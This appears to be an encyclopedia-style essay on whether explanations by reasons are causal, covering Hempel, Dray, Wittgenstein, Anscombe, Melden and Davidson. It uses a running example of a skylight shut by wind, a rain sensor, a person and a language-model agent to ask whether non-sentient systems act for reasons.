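# Explaining action by reasons and by mechanisms, and whether the difference holds for systems that may not be sentient

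## Two ways of explaining what something does

People explain a rock fall by its causes, such as the melting of the ice that held the rock in place. They explain why a woman left a party early by giving her reasons, such as wanting to catch the last train at ten. Philosophers call the second kind a reason explanation, or an intentional explanation. It accounts for what an agent did by citing the considerations, beliefs, desires or intentions in light of which she acted. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued about how reason explanations relate to causal ones and how deep the difference goes. The debate now includes machines, because some computer programs do jobs that people used to do and answer in whole sentences when asked why.

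Suppose that a skylight stood open at noon and is shut by four. Here are four ways that might have come about:

1. A gust of wind slams it.
2. Rain falls on a sensor on the roof, and a motor winds the skylight shut.
3. A woman called Ruth, working at her desk, notices that it is raining, gets up and shuts it.
4. A language-model agent that runs the heating, blinds and windows of the house sends the motor a command to shut it, and writes in the household log that rain is forecast.

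"Because of the rain" is the wrong answer in the wind case, even if the wind and the rain arrived together. It is a natural answer in the other three cases, but does it mean the same thing in each?

In the sensor case it seems to mean only that water set off a motor. In Ruth's case it seems to mean more, since she also saw the rain as a good reason to shut the skylight, and other people can understand why. The agent case is harder because the log contains the sort of sentence Ruth would give if asked, but it is not obvious that the sentence is related to what happened in the same way.

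A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces text by repeating that prediction. Engineers call it an agent once they connect its output to tools, such as a motor controller, and let it run through many steps without supervision. That usage leaves open whether it is an agent in the philosophers' sense, a thing that acts for reasons. Explainable AI is the field that tries to help people understand the output of AI systems, for instance by estimating which parts of the input affected it most.

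### Kinds of reason

The word "reason" does several jobs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) has a threefold classification that keeps them apart.

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. If rain is coming through the skylight onto a wooden floor, that is a normative reason for Ruth to shut it, whether or not she has noticed. Such a reason need not be decisive. If the room is full of smoke, she also has a reason to leave the skylight open, and what she ought to do depends on which reason is stronger.

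A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent took to favour the action and acted on. Often the same consideration both favours the action and motivates the agent. Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone who eats more spinach because she needs iron. But people can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different reason. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but that is not why she introduced it.

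There are also explanatory reasons, the facts that explain why the agent did what she did. Some are merely explanatory, because they neither favour the action nor figure in the agent's thinking. Perhaps Ruth is jumpy about the weather. Her jumpiness explains why she is out of her chair at the first drop, but it doesn't favour shutting the skylight, and she doesn't treat it as a reason to. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has a similar example in Othello, whose jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona although it is not the consideration he acts on.

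A false belief shows how the three kinds differ. Suppose Ruth hears water hitting her window, concludes that it is raining, and shuts the skylight. The sky is actually clear, the water is coming from a neighbour's sprinkler, and none of it is coming near the roof.

- Rain gives her no normative reason to shut the skylight, because there is no rain.
- Her motivating reason, the thing she took to favour shutting it, was that it was raining.
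- The fact that explains what she did is that she believed it was raining, and this is a fact about Ruth, whatever the weather.

It is tempting to merge the last two and say that her reason was her belief. But Ruth was not thinking about her own state of mind. She was thinking about the weather and the floor. Othello, too, broods on what Desdemona has done, and hardly at all on what he believes about it. There are cases in which a belief really is the consideration someone acts on: a man who goes to the doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him may be treating his own conviction as the symptom. They are unusual. (Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be anyone's reason at all, or only an apparent one.)

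If someone sprays the rain sensor with a hose under a clear sky, the motor shuts the skylight because the sensor is wet. It is hard to see how saying that the sensor "took it to be raining" could be more than a figure of speech.

The agent's case is harder to explain. Suppose the weather service sends the agent the forecast for a different town, and the agent shuts the skylight and writes that rain is forecast. This appears to have everything Ruth's mistake had: no rain is on the way, the agent cites rain, and the wrong forecast changed something inside the system. But what the agent wrote does not by itself show that the forecast led it to shut the skylight. A standing instruction to close all the windows at four would have produced the same command, and the model could still have written that rain was forecast.

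Human beings do not always act for reasons either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man is simply disposed to turn on a radio and sees nothing to be said for doing so. An observer could predict what he does, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers conclude that a reason explanation has to bring out what the agent saw in the action. On this view, a man who shut skylights whenever water touched his head, and saw no point in it, would have more in common with the sensor than with Ruth. But this requirement is hard to reconcile with some philosophers' suggestion that animals and young children act for reasons, since a dog that comes in out of the rain may have no thoughts about what is good or what counts in favour of an action.

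### Causes and mechanisms

An explanation here is an answer to a "why" question, and a causal explanation is one that gives information about causes. Bradford Skow's *Causal explanation* compares three theories of how much information it must give, and the choice between them affects how easily Ruth's case counts as causal.

On the simplest theory, a causal explanation has to identify at least one cause. "The motor ran because it rained" passes.

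David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, set a weaker requirement. He argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is enormous. A car crash might have an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner among its causes, and each of those has causes of its own. The information can be quite abstract, or even negative. If someone asks why the CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, "coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a plot. As Skow states Lewis's test, an answer must rule out at least one complete hypothesis about what the causes were. Skow worries that this test is far too permissive. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" would count as a true causal explanation, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost broke the window.

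James Woodward required more of a causal explanation, which on his account has to convey how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. His view, which philosophers call interventionism (Skow's word is "manipulationist"), is that X causes Y if some change made to X alone would change Y. For example, drying the sensor would keep the skylight open. On this account, the absence of ghosts does not explain the broken window, because it gives no clue to how anyone could have kept the window from breaking. But Skow has a counterexample here too, in which he breaks a window with a bat while hidden confederates are ready to break it at the same moment and in the same way if he fails to. The blow from the bat surely explains the breakage, even though the window would have broken in the same way if he had not swung.

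On any of the three theories, there is a good case that "Ruth shut the skylight because it was raining" is a causal explanation. The rain made the noise, the noise led her to believe that it was raining, and she got up. But some reasons cannot be causes. Skow describes a student, Jones, who bets her friends that there are infinitely many prime numbers and celebrates weeks later when her class reaches the proof. Her reason for celebrating is that there are infinitely many primes, and a fact about numbers does not cause anything. The agent's log entry raises a milder version of the problem, because future rain cannot cause a skylight to close now, although a forecast can.

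One way to treat the reason explanation as causal is to say that Jones is celebrating because she believes that there are infinitely many primes, and that this belief caused the celebration. Skow thinks this version is too simple, and adds that philosophers dispute whether any version can succeed.

A causal explanation can leave out how the cause produced its effect. "Because it rained" names a cause of the motor's running but does not describe the mechanism in between. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the thing to be explained. This is close to the "minimal" definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). That definition grew out of stricter ones, such as the one in *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which required that a mechanism produce regular changes. The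 minimal definition drops this requirement, so a mechanism may work only once, and it does not require that the mechanism serve any purpose.

The sensor case has all the elements. The phenomenon is that the skylight shuts when it rains. The parts are a plate with two metal tracks on it, a relay, a motor and a chain. Water bridges the tracks and lets a current pass, the current closes the relay, the relay switches on the motor, and the motor pulls the chain. Organisation matters as much as the parts do, because the same parts spread out on a table would not shut the skylight.

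The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of mechanistic explanation, etiological and constitutive. An etiological explanation describes how this house came to have a skylight that shuts in the rain, perhaps because a previous owner's bedroom flooded. A constitutive explanation describes how the plate, the relay and the motor work together to shut it.

Ruth is also made of parts. The sound of the rain moves her eardrum, and signals pass along nerves to her brain and then to her muscles. A physiologist could in principle trace this whole process without mentioning that rain damages floors. An engineer could likewise trace the arithmetic inside the language model from the forecast to the command. Everyone in the dispute can accept this. It is harder to say how this kind of account relates to the explanation that Ruth shut the skylight because it was raining.

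### Being about something, feeling, and using concepts

Ruth's belief is about the weather. Philosophers call the property of being about something, or of standing for it, intentionality. The word has little to do with intentions in the everyday sense. Hopes, fears and beliefs all have intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that the words and pictures people use to convey what they think have it too.

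Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, later noticed that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, whereas a cause and its effect must both exist. In the sprinkler case, for example, the water on the window existed and caused Ruth's belief, but the rain that her belief was about did not exist.

Philosophers call intentionality derived when it comes from a thing's users or makers, and original when it does not. A wet sensor indicates rain because somebody sold it as a rain sensor, and the same plate would indicate leaks if it were sold as a leak detector. Ruth's belief does not seem to depend on a label. The words "rain is forecast" in the agent's log mean something in English whoever or whatever produces them, but it is much less clear whether anything inside the agent is about rain in its own right, as Ruth's belief is.

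Sentience is the capacity to feel or to have conscious experience. Sapience is the capacity to use concepts and to give, assess and be bound by reasons. A cat that dislikes getting wet is sentient, but we don't expect it to justify its dislike. The rain sensor has neither capacity. Ruth has both. She can feel the damp, and if her brother tells her that it is only the sprinkler, she can see that her reason for closing the skylight no longer holds and open it again. Human adults have both capacities, which makes it easy to treat them as one. The agent makes this harder, because it produces and revises statements of reasons, as a sapient creature would, but gives no clear sign of feeling anything.

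### Four questions

People who argue about whether a machine can have reasons are often arguing about several things at once:

1. Are reason explanations a kind of causal explanation? The view that they are is causalism.
2. Do reason explanations reduce to explanations by mechanism, so that a full account of the parts would leave the reasons nothing to add?
3. What must a thing be like to have reasons at all?
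4. Must it be sentient?

A philosopher can accept causalism and still reject reduction, just as someone can know that rain set off the motor without knowing anything about relays. Sentience is only one candidate for what a thing needs in order to have reasons. Others are sapience, original intentionality, and some suitable pattern of behaviour.

Causalism does not settle whether a system must be sentient to act for reasons. Suppose that causalism is true, so that Ruth shut the skylight because it was raining only if her belief about the rain caused her to shut it. Suppose too that engineers find a state inside the agent's language model that varies with the forecast, and that when they alter only this state, the skylight stays open. The state then plays the causal role that causalists require of a belief. Two causalists could accept all of this and still disagree. One thinks that any state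 that plays this kind of role is a belief, so the agent shut the skylight for a reason, whether or not it feels anything. The other thinks that only conscious creatures have beliefs, so the state is no more a belief than the water on the sensor is. Neither can appeal to causalism against the other, since both accept it, and two opponents of causalism could disagree in the same way.

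## How reasons came to be set apart from causes, up to 1962

The dispute over causalism grew out of an older one about whether historians explain people's actions the way physicists explain an eclipse. In the late nineteenth century the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey denied this, holding that we explain nature but understand people. Queloz's *Two Orders of Things* (2017) traces the contrast to Dilthey and the historian Johann Gustav Droysen. For them, explaining meant giving causes, while understanding meant grasping the purpose of what someone did, partly by entering into her point of view. Between the two world wars the idea lost influence to philosophers who wanted a single method for all the sciences.

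### Hempel's covering laws

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel gave the single-method view an exact form in 1942, in a paper on general laws in history. To explain an event, on his account, is to deduce it from laws and particular facts:

1. Conditions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ held at certain times and places.
2. According to general laws L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ, an event of kind E occurs whenever conditions of those kinds hold.
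3. Therefore an event of kind E occurred.

The first two lines need good empirical support, and the third must follow from them logically. Philosophers came to call this the covering-law model, a name Hempel himself used in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962).

Everyday explanations rarely look like this. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel gives the example of a lump of butter that melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan. People leave out the fact that butter melts when it gets hot enough, but Hempel thought the explanation relied on it. He also allowed for statistical laws, which make an event probable without guaranteeing it.

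Now take a historical action. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV of France withdrew the military pressure he had been putting on Holland, and William of Orange was able to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life. Louis was annoyed with the English king, James II, who had just refused his help. But he had also calculated that if William landed in England there would be civil war and long troubles, and that meanwhile he could conquer Europe at leisure. On Hempel's model, the explanation would go something like this:

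- **Conditions:** Louis wanted a free hand in Europe. He believed that William's landing would keep the English and the Dutch busy, and that William would go if France stopped threatening Holland.
- **Law:** Any ruler with that aim and those beliefs stops the threats.
- **Event:** Louis stopped the threats.

No historian writes like this, and it is hard to state the law so that it is true and applies to anyone besides Louis. Hempel conceded the first point, saying that historians usually offer an "explanation sketch" with gaps where the laws should go. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) lists the kinds of law he had in mind, including regularities of individual psychology and of group behaviour, such as that groups migrate to places with better living conditions. Karl Popper, who had proposed a similar model before Hempel, thought the laws were often too trivial to mention. If we say that Caesar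 crossed the Rubicon because he was ambitious and energetic, we rely on some truism about ambitious and energetic people.

Hempel also argued that Dilthey's kind of understanding is a way of forming hypotheses. A historian who imagines herself in Louis's place is forming a hypothesis about how people behave in such a situation. Imagining may be a good way to find a hypothesis, but it does not show that the hypothesis is true. It is also unnecessary, since someone who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler might still explain what he did from what psychologists know about paranoia.

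### Dray's reply

William Dray, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thought that Hempel had missed what historians are doing. His main example in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) was Trevelyan's account of Louis. Dray argued that Trevelyan gives us Louis's calculation, and that once we can follow it, we see that withdrawing was "the thing to have done", given what Louis wanted and believed. This is different from learning that rulers generally do it. Dray called explanations that show an action to be reasonable in this way rational explanations.

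On his account, Louis need not have recited the calculation to himself, because people often see immediately what to do. The historian need not approve of what Louis did. Louis was wrong about England, and a historian may also have to take account of aims or principles that she finds repellent. But she must be able to see that Louis's reasons would have been good ones if things had been as he thought, and not just record the reasons he claimed to have.

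An explanation like this assumes something general, but it need not be a law. Suppose that Disraeli attacked Peel, his own party's leader, because Peel was ruining the landowners. If that was a good reason for Disraeli, it would be a good reason for anyone sufficiently like him in a sufficiently similar situation. The explanation therefore assumes that in such a situation, the thing to do is attack. Dray called this a principle of action. If ten other politicians in the same position kept quiet, they would refute a law that politicians in that position attack, but not the principle, since they may have failed to do what they had good reason to do. The principle would still explain why Disraeli attacked.

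The word "because" can introduce a reason or a cause, so it can be hard to tell which kind of explanation someone is giving. Trevelyan wrote that it was no wonder that King William of England, who had weak lungs, lived outside smoky London when he could. Dray pointed out that this could mean either that anyone with weak lungs would have done so or that any sensible person would have.

Hempel replied in 1961, in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that even if withdrawing was the sensible thing for Louis to do, this does not yet give us grounds for thinking that he did it, because people often fail to do the sensible thing. To conclude that he withdrew, we have to add that Louis was a rational agent and that rational agents in his situation do withdraw, and this second addition looks like a law.

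The objection is a good one, and Dray's book only begins to answer it. He held that we presume people act for sufficient reasons, rather than learning this from a series of cases, and that we give up the presumption in a particular case only when there is evidence against it. But if evidence can count against the presumption, it is hard to see why evidence should not also count for it. The presumption would then look much like the loose psychological laws that Hempel had in mind.

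Dray did not conclude that reasons cannot be causes. He criticised Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher, for arguing in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that motives cannot be causes because they are not happenings. For Ryle, explaining an action by ambition is like explaining a broken window by the brittleness of the glass. Both explanations fit what happened into a pattern, and neither ambition nor brittleness is an event. Dray replied that a standing condition can be a cause just as an event can. He also objected that the pattern leaves out what the agent saw in the action, so someone who wanted to know what Smith was up to would not be satisfied to hear which of his tendencies he was exercising.

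Dray's example of a reason that is also a cause is a strike at Newcastle in 1816. A historian wrote that low wages and expensive bread caused it, and the strikers considered these same things when they decided to stop work. For Dray, we give their reason when we take their point of view, and the cause when we take that of someone who might want to start or prevent a strike. His argument therefore separates reasons from laws but leaves open whether reasons are causes.

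### Wittgenstein on reasons and causes

Ludwig Wittgenstein had gone further in the early 1930s, when he told his students at Cambridge that reasons and causes are "two different orders of things". His best-known argument for this is in the *Blue Book*, a set of notes he dictated to them. He argued that a statement about the cause of an action is a hypothesis, which is well founded if a number of experiences support it. A person who gives her reason is not putting forward a hypothesis and needs no such experiences.

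Suppose that Ruth, who shut her skylight because it was raining, also gets headaches. To find out what causes them, she might keep a diary for a few months and notice that they come after red wine. She could easily be wrong, and her doctor could know better. But if her brother asks why she shut the skylight, she can tell him without looking up what she usually does when it rains. Wittgenstein thought that knowing our reasons in this way tempts us to mistake them for a special sort of cause, one that we see "from the inside".

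The argument seems to be that Ruth knows her reasons for certain but can only guess at the causes of what she does, so her reasons are not causes. As Queloz points out, that would be a bad argument. Being sure about one thing and unsure about another does not show that they are different things. I may know perfectly well who my father is and have no idea who the man in the mask is, and the man in the mask may still be my father.

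Queloz defends a better reading, on which the point is about what makes an answer correct. Imagine a man who can always guess what Ruth is thinking. Wittgenstein says we would establish that he had guessed right by asking Ruth, who is truthful. Her sincere answer settles the matter, rather than serving as evidence that a better instrument might one day overrule, because what someone sincerely gives as her reason is what we call her reason. Her sincerity does not settle whether her opinion about the wine is correct.

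There are two difficulties with this. The first comes from Wittgenstein, who noticed that we sometimes know a cause without collecting evidence. Someone who jumps because he saw a light can tell you so straight away. The philosopher Severin Schroeder concluded that a person may be an authority on his reasons even if they are causes. Queloz replies that we know causes in this way only in exceptional cases, but normally know our own reasons in this way. The second difficulty is self-deception. A man may sincerely say that he gave to the hospital out of kindness, while his friends, who have noticed that he gives only when there is a plaque, think otherwise. If they can be right, something besides his sincere answer determines what his reason was. Queloz treats self-deception as a special case that makes sense only in relation to the normal one. That may be so, but the friends seem to be reasoning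 from evidence, much as Ruth did about the wine.

Wittgenstein had a separate argument, about justification. If I come to believe a theory after eating clear soup, he said, the soup may be the cause of my belief but it isn't my reason for it. A train driver who stops at a red light and says "the signal says to stop here" is citing a rule that justifies what he did. The cause of his stopping may be habit or a pathway in his nervous system, and he needn't know anything about that.

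Like the case of the neighbour's sprinkler, this separates Ruth's reason from her state of mind. But it does little to undermine causalism, because a causalist can agree that the reason is what Ruth believed and add that Ruth's believing it got her out of her chair. Queloz accepts that Wittgenstein's arguments bear mainly on whether reasons are causes, and much less on whether explanations that cite reasons are causal.

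### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, turned to the explanations themselves. In *Intention* (1957) she argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sets out three sorts of reply that show that the question does not apply:

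- **"I didn't know I was doing that."** A man sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking that it is weed killer. Ask him why he is putting grass killer on his lawn and he will be horrified.
- **"It was involuntary."** Anscombe's example is the jerk that the body sometimes gives when one is falling asleep.
- **A reply that only gives evidence or a cause.** If someone says that he knocked over a cup because he saw a face at the window and it made him jump, he has said what produced the movement, but he has not given a reason for it.

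"No particular reason" is not on the list, because the question still applies and this is an answer to it. Anscombe compared it to answering "none" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket.

The first reply also shows that the question applies to an action only under some descriptions. The man with the spray was killing weeds intentionally and grass unintentionally, with the same arm movements. Anscombe built on this in her most famous example. A man is pumping drinking water into a house, and he knows that someone has poisoned the source. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the house's water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there.

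Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and each earlier description is a means to the later ones. You can go back through the series by asking "How?". He is poisoning them by filling the tank, and filling the tank by working the pump. His arm is also casting a shadow on the rockery, but if you ask why he is doing that, he may say he hadn't noticed, in which case it isn't part of the series. His purpose connects the descriptions, and nobody has to look for an event in his mind just before he took hold of the handle.

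Anscombe thought that motives work in a similar way. When we say that love of truth caused a man to speak up, she argued, we are interpreting what he did, not reporting what produced it. She distinguished revenge and gratitude from causes too, although they may look more like causes because they go back to something that has already happened. Someone takes revenge only if he thinks the past event was bad and sees his own action as doing harm in return, whereas a face at the window can make him jump without any such thought.

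These are good grounds for thinking that reasons make sense of actions and that mere causes, like the face, do not. They do not show that a reason cannot also be a cause. Singh explains that Anscombe had a further ground for denying that a reason can be a cause. She held that a cause must be separate from the action, and she did not think that an intention or a reason is separate from it in that way.

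### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden turned a thought of this kind into a direct argument in *Free Action* (1961). The book belonged to a series of small red volumes, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, that did much to persuade philosophers that reasons are not causes. In outline, the argument goes:

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. We identify an intention by the action that it is an intention to do.
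3. So an intention is not logically distinct from that action.
4. So an intention cannot be the cause of that action.

The first step comes from David Hume, who held that we learn only from experience what causes what. An electrician can describe a short circuit completely without mentioning the fire it started. The second step is that intentions are different. It is hard to say what makes Ruth's intention an intention to shut the skylight, rather than to open the door, without mentioning shutting the skylight. The same seems to be true of her reason, which is a reason *for* shutting it.

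Melden's argument depends on how strongly we read its first step. Suppose that Ruth gets up to shut the skylight, the phone rings, and she forgets about it. She had the intention but never performed the action, so the two are distinct at least in the sense that there can be one without the other. The second step shows that we need to mention the action in order to say which intention it was. That leads to Melden's conclusion only if the first step requires that we be able to identify a cause without mentioning its effect.

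This is doubtful. Dray mentions in passing that a wound can cause a scar. A mark is a scar only if a wound left it, so the two are logically connected, yet wounds do cause scars. Someone defending Melden could reply that we can also describe the scar as a patch of thickened skin, but have no such alternative description of an intention. That is a different argument, though, and it depends on whether anyone could ever find such a description, for example by studying Ruth's brain.

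Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, notes that Melden rejected only what he called Humean causal explanation. Someone who does not accept Hume's requirement that causes be logically independent of their effects could therefore agree that intentions and actions are logically connected and still think that intentions causally explain actions. Stout points out that Aristotle said a man walks in order to be healthy and called that the cause. Donald Davidson responded differently in 1963, arguing that whether one event causes another does not depend on how anyone describes them.

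## Davidson's case that reasons are causes, 1963 to 1980

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus, and notes that people now often regard causalism, the view that reasons are causes, as an obvious truth. Davidson considered it the ancient and commonsense position. Over the next fifteen years he worked out what the view committed him to, and changed his mind about some of it. The papers are in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), first published in 1980.

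### Primary reasons

According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, which he called a pro attitude, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The attitude and the belief together make up her primary reason. For example, Ruth wants to keep the floor dry and believes that shutting the skylight will keep it dry.

Davidson uses "pro attitude" broadly, to cover desires, moral views, economic prejudices, lifelong tastes and passing fancies. An agent can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worth doing. A man might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and not believe it was worth doing even at the moment he gave in. People rarely mention both the pro attitude and the belief that make up a primary reason, because one usually makes the other obvious. A sailor who says she is easing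 the jib because she thinks that will stop the mainsail from backing needn't add that she wants to stop it.

Like Anscombe's question "Why?", a primary reason applies to an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and by the same act unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it is not a reason he had for alerting the prowler.

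On this usage, Ruth's reason is a pair of attitudes, whereas her motivating reason is the rain as she took it to be. Davidson thought the attitudes, believing and wanting, were causes.

### The "because" challenge

Suppose Ruth has two reasons to shut the skylight. It is raining, and she wants to keep the floor dry. Her brother is also practising the trumpet in the garden shed, and she wants some quiet. She believes shutting the skylight would achieve both. She shuts it because of the trumpet.

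Ruth wanted quiet and a dry floor, and she believed that shutting the skylight would give her both. Each desire, with its belief, counted in favor of shutting it, and shutting it did keep out both the noise and the water. Yet she shut it because of the trumpet, not the rain. Davidson's central point against his opponents was that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason why she did it. An account of reasons has to explain what the word "because" adds, and he proposed that it adds causation. Ruth's desire for quiet, together with her belief about the skylight, caused her to get up and shut it, while her desire for a dry floor did not.

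People often knowingly act on the worse of two reasons, so we can't identify the reason someone acted on by asking which was better. Ruth may think the floor matters more than her peace and quiet and still have got up because of the trumpet. Davidson relied on this point in a later paper about weakness of will, where he argued that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best.

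Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein suggested instead that a reason explains an action by redescribing it so that it fits a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and we understand what he did when we learn that he was approaching a turn and was signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons do this. But a driver who knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm at the right moment, may have raised it to wave to a friend. In Ruth's case, "she was keeping out the rain" and "she was shutting out the noise" both fit her action into a familiar pattern, so we need to know which reason she acted on before we can choose between them.

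Asking Ruth might not settle which reason she acted on, because she may be sincere and still be wrong, like the man who gives to the hospital only when there is a plaque. She has told her brother that she loves hearing him play, and she would much rather think that the rain was her reason. In Davidson's own example, someone who is poisoning Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive caused the act.

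A more promising idea is to ask what Ruth would have done otherwise. She would have stayed in her chair without the trumpet, but would have got up even without the rain. This is close to what interventionists mean by causation, so it hardly gives Davidson's opponents a non-causal alternative. It also has the same trouble as interventionism with Skow's broken window. Ruth might have been about to get up because of the rain, and would have shut the skylight a minute later if the trumpet had not started.

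Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for reasons causing actions is that there is no real alternative. That argument is only as strong as the search for alternatives, and Davidson's wording allows for this. He said that "failing a satisfactory alternative" the best argument for a causal scheme is that it alone promises to account for the connection between reasons and actions. This doesn't prove that reasons are causes, but it leaves anyone who denies it with the burden of explaining how the trumpet example differs from the rain example.

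### Causes under other descriptions

Davidson also had to answer the arguments that reasons could not be causes. One of these was Melden's logical connection argument, and Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. Suppose that A caused B. Then we can call A "the cause of B", and it follows that the cause of B caused B. This sentence is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Similarly, calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but the injury and its cause are still separate events.

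Davidson also thought the logical connection between a desire and an action was looser than Melden supposed, because desires also show themselves in feelings and in actions they give no reason for. If wanting to turn on the light were simply a disposition to do whatever one thinks will turn it on, the connection would be tight, and "He flipped the switch because he wanted the light on" would tell us about as much as "it dissolved because it was soluble".

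A harder objection rests on David Hume's view that if one thing causes another, then things like the first are always followed by things like the second. No such law connects wanting quiet with shutting skylights. Davidson agreed, and he didn't think anyone could turn our rough generalisations about motives into laws that would reliably predict what people do. A consideration that looks afterwards like *the* reason was one of many at the time, and citing it doesn't show how the agent weighed it against the others. In a 1976 paper on Hempel's account of action, Davidson guessed that people act on only a tiny fraction of the reasons they have.

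Davidson answered that Hume's claim can mean two things. It may mean that "A caused B" implies a law about the kinds of event that the sentence mentions, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 of one paper with events reported on page 13 of another. Davidson thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for a law about hurricanes and catastrophes, since the laws that could predict the damage precisely would not contain either concept. We can still know that the hurricane caused the catastrophe without knowing those laws, just as someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it.

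So a law may cover Ruth's wanting quiet and her getting up, but it may be a law of neurology, chemistry or physics with no term for wanting. On this view, Hempel was right in his dispute with Dray that where there is a cause there is a law, but Dray was also right that a historian can explain what Louis XIV did without having one.

Davidson answered the objection that beliefs and desires are states, and that only an event can be a cause, much as Dray had answered Ryle. He added that we can usually find an event as well, such as Melden's driver noticing that his turn is coming up, or Ruth hearing the first few notes.

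Davidson was less convincing about Wittgenstein's point that Ruth normally knows her reasons without collecting evidence. He replied that we sometimes recognise a causal connection from a single case, so knowledge of causes need not rest on induction. As Speaks observes, this shows that Ruth could know the cause of her action without induction, but it does not explain how she knows it.

### Deviant causal chains

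Davidson already knew in 1963 that acting for a reason could not quite be defined as behaviour caused by a suitable belief and desire, even if causation separates the trumpet from the rain. The difficulty is deviant causal chains, in which an agent's belief and desire cause the behaviour they favour, but in a way that does not make it intentional.

Davidson took one example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire to kill his victim led to the death, but it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that for the killing to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which was to kill the victim with the bullet. Davidson wasn't sure whether this condition solved the problem of the pigs, but he was sure it didn't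 solve his own example from 1973, in which the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent.

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hand loosens. The result is the same as if he had decided to drop the other man, but the climber never decided to, and he did not loosen his hold intentionally.

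Davidson thought it would not help to require that the climber's belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold, and that this want then make him loosen it, because the same question arises at each step. The belief and desire could unnerve him into wanting to loosen his hold, or the want could unnerve him into loosening it.

By then he had come to "despair of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it. In a note to a 1978 paper he admitted that in 1963 he had expected to do this without circularity. He gave two grounds for changing his mind. First, the right way of causing an action presumably runs through something like reasoning, in which the agent settles what to do in the light of conflicting desires and conflicting evidence. Describing this would require notions such as good evidence and good reasons for believing, which go beyond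 the belief, desire and cause that the definition was supposed to use. Second, a complete definition would amount to a law that whenever someone has certain beliefs and desires, and certain further conditions hold, she acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains, Davidson's general denial that there are strict laws of this kind therefore rules out a complete definition too.

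Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. To some extent it does, since he had complained that they could not say what the word meant, and now he could say only that it meant causing of the right sort. But the climber example does not show that a reason can explain an action without causing it, so the argument from Ruth's two reasons still stands. Davidson did lose the hope of building the idea of acting for a reason out of simpler ideas.

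Other philosophers have been more hopeful. Speaks sketches one proposal on which a basic action, such as opening one's hand, is intentional only if the agent's attitudes keep guiding it while it happens. Anything further she brings about is intentional only if it happens according to her plan. This seems right about the climber, who wasn't guiding his fingers. But it won't be the definition Davidson wanted unless someone can say what guidance is without mentioning intention.

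### Anomalous monism

The reply to Hume relied on there being a law somewhere. In "Mental Events", a paper of 1970, Davidson asked what else follows if there is one. He counted an event as mental if we can pick it out with a verb such as "believe", "intend" or "notice", used to say what someone believes, intends or notices. He then set out three principles:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. If a man sees that a ship is approaching, the ship has caused him to believe that it is.
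2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law has no escape clauses such as "other things being equal".
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson thought that all three principles were true, although they look inconsistent. By the first two, a strict law covers Ruth's hearing that her brother has started to play, and the third seems to rule out such a law. Davidson took an event to be a particular thing that happens once but that we can describe in many ways. For instance, we can also describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 as the cause of the destruction of Pompeii. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to an event only when we describe it in the right terms. The third principle means only that "noticing that he has started to play" is not one of those terms.

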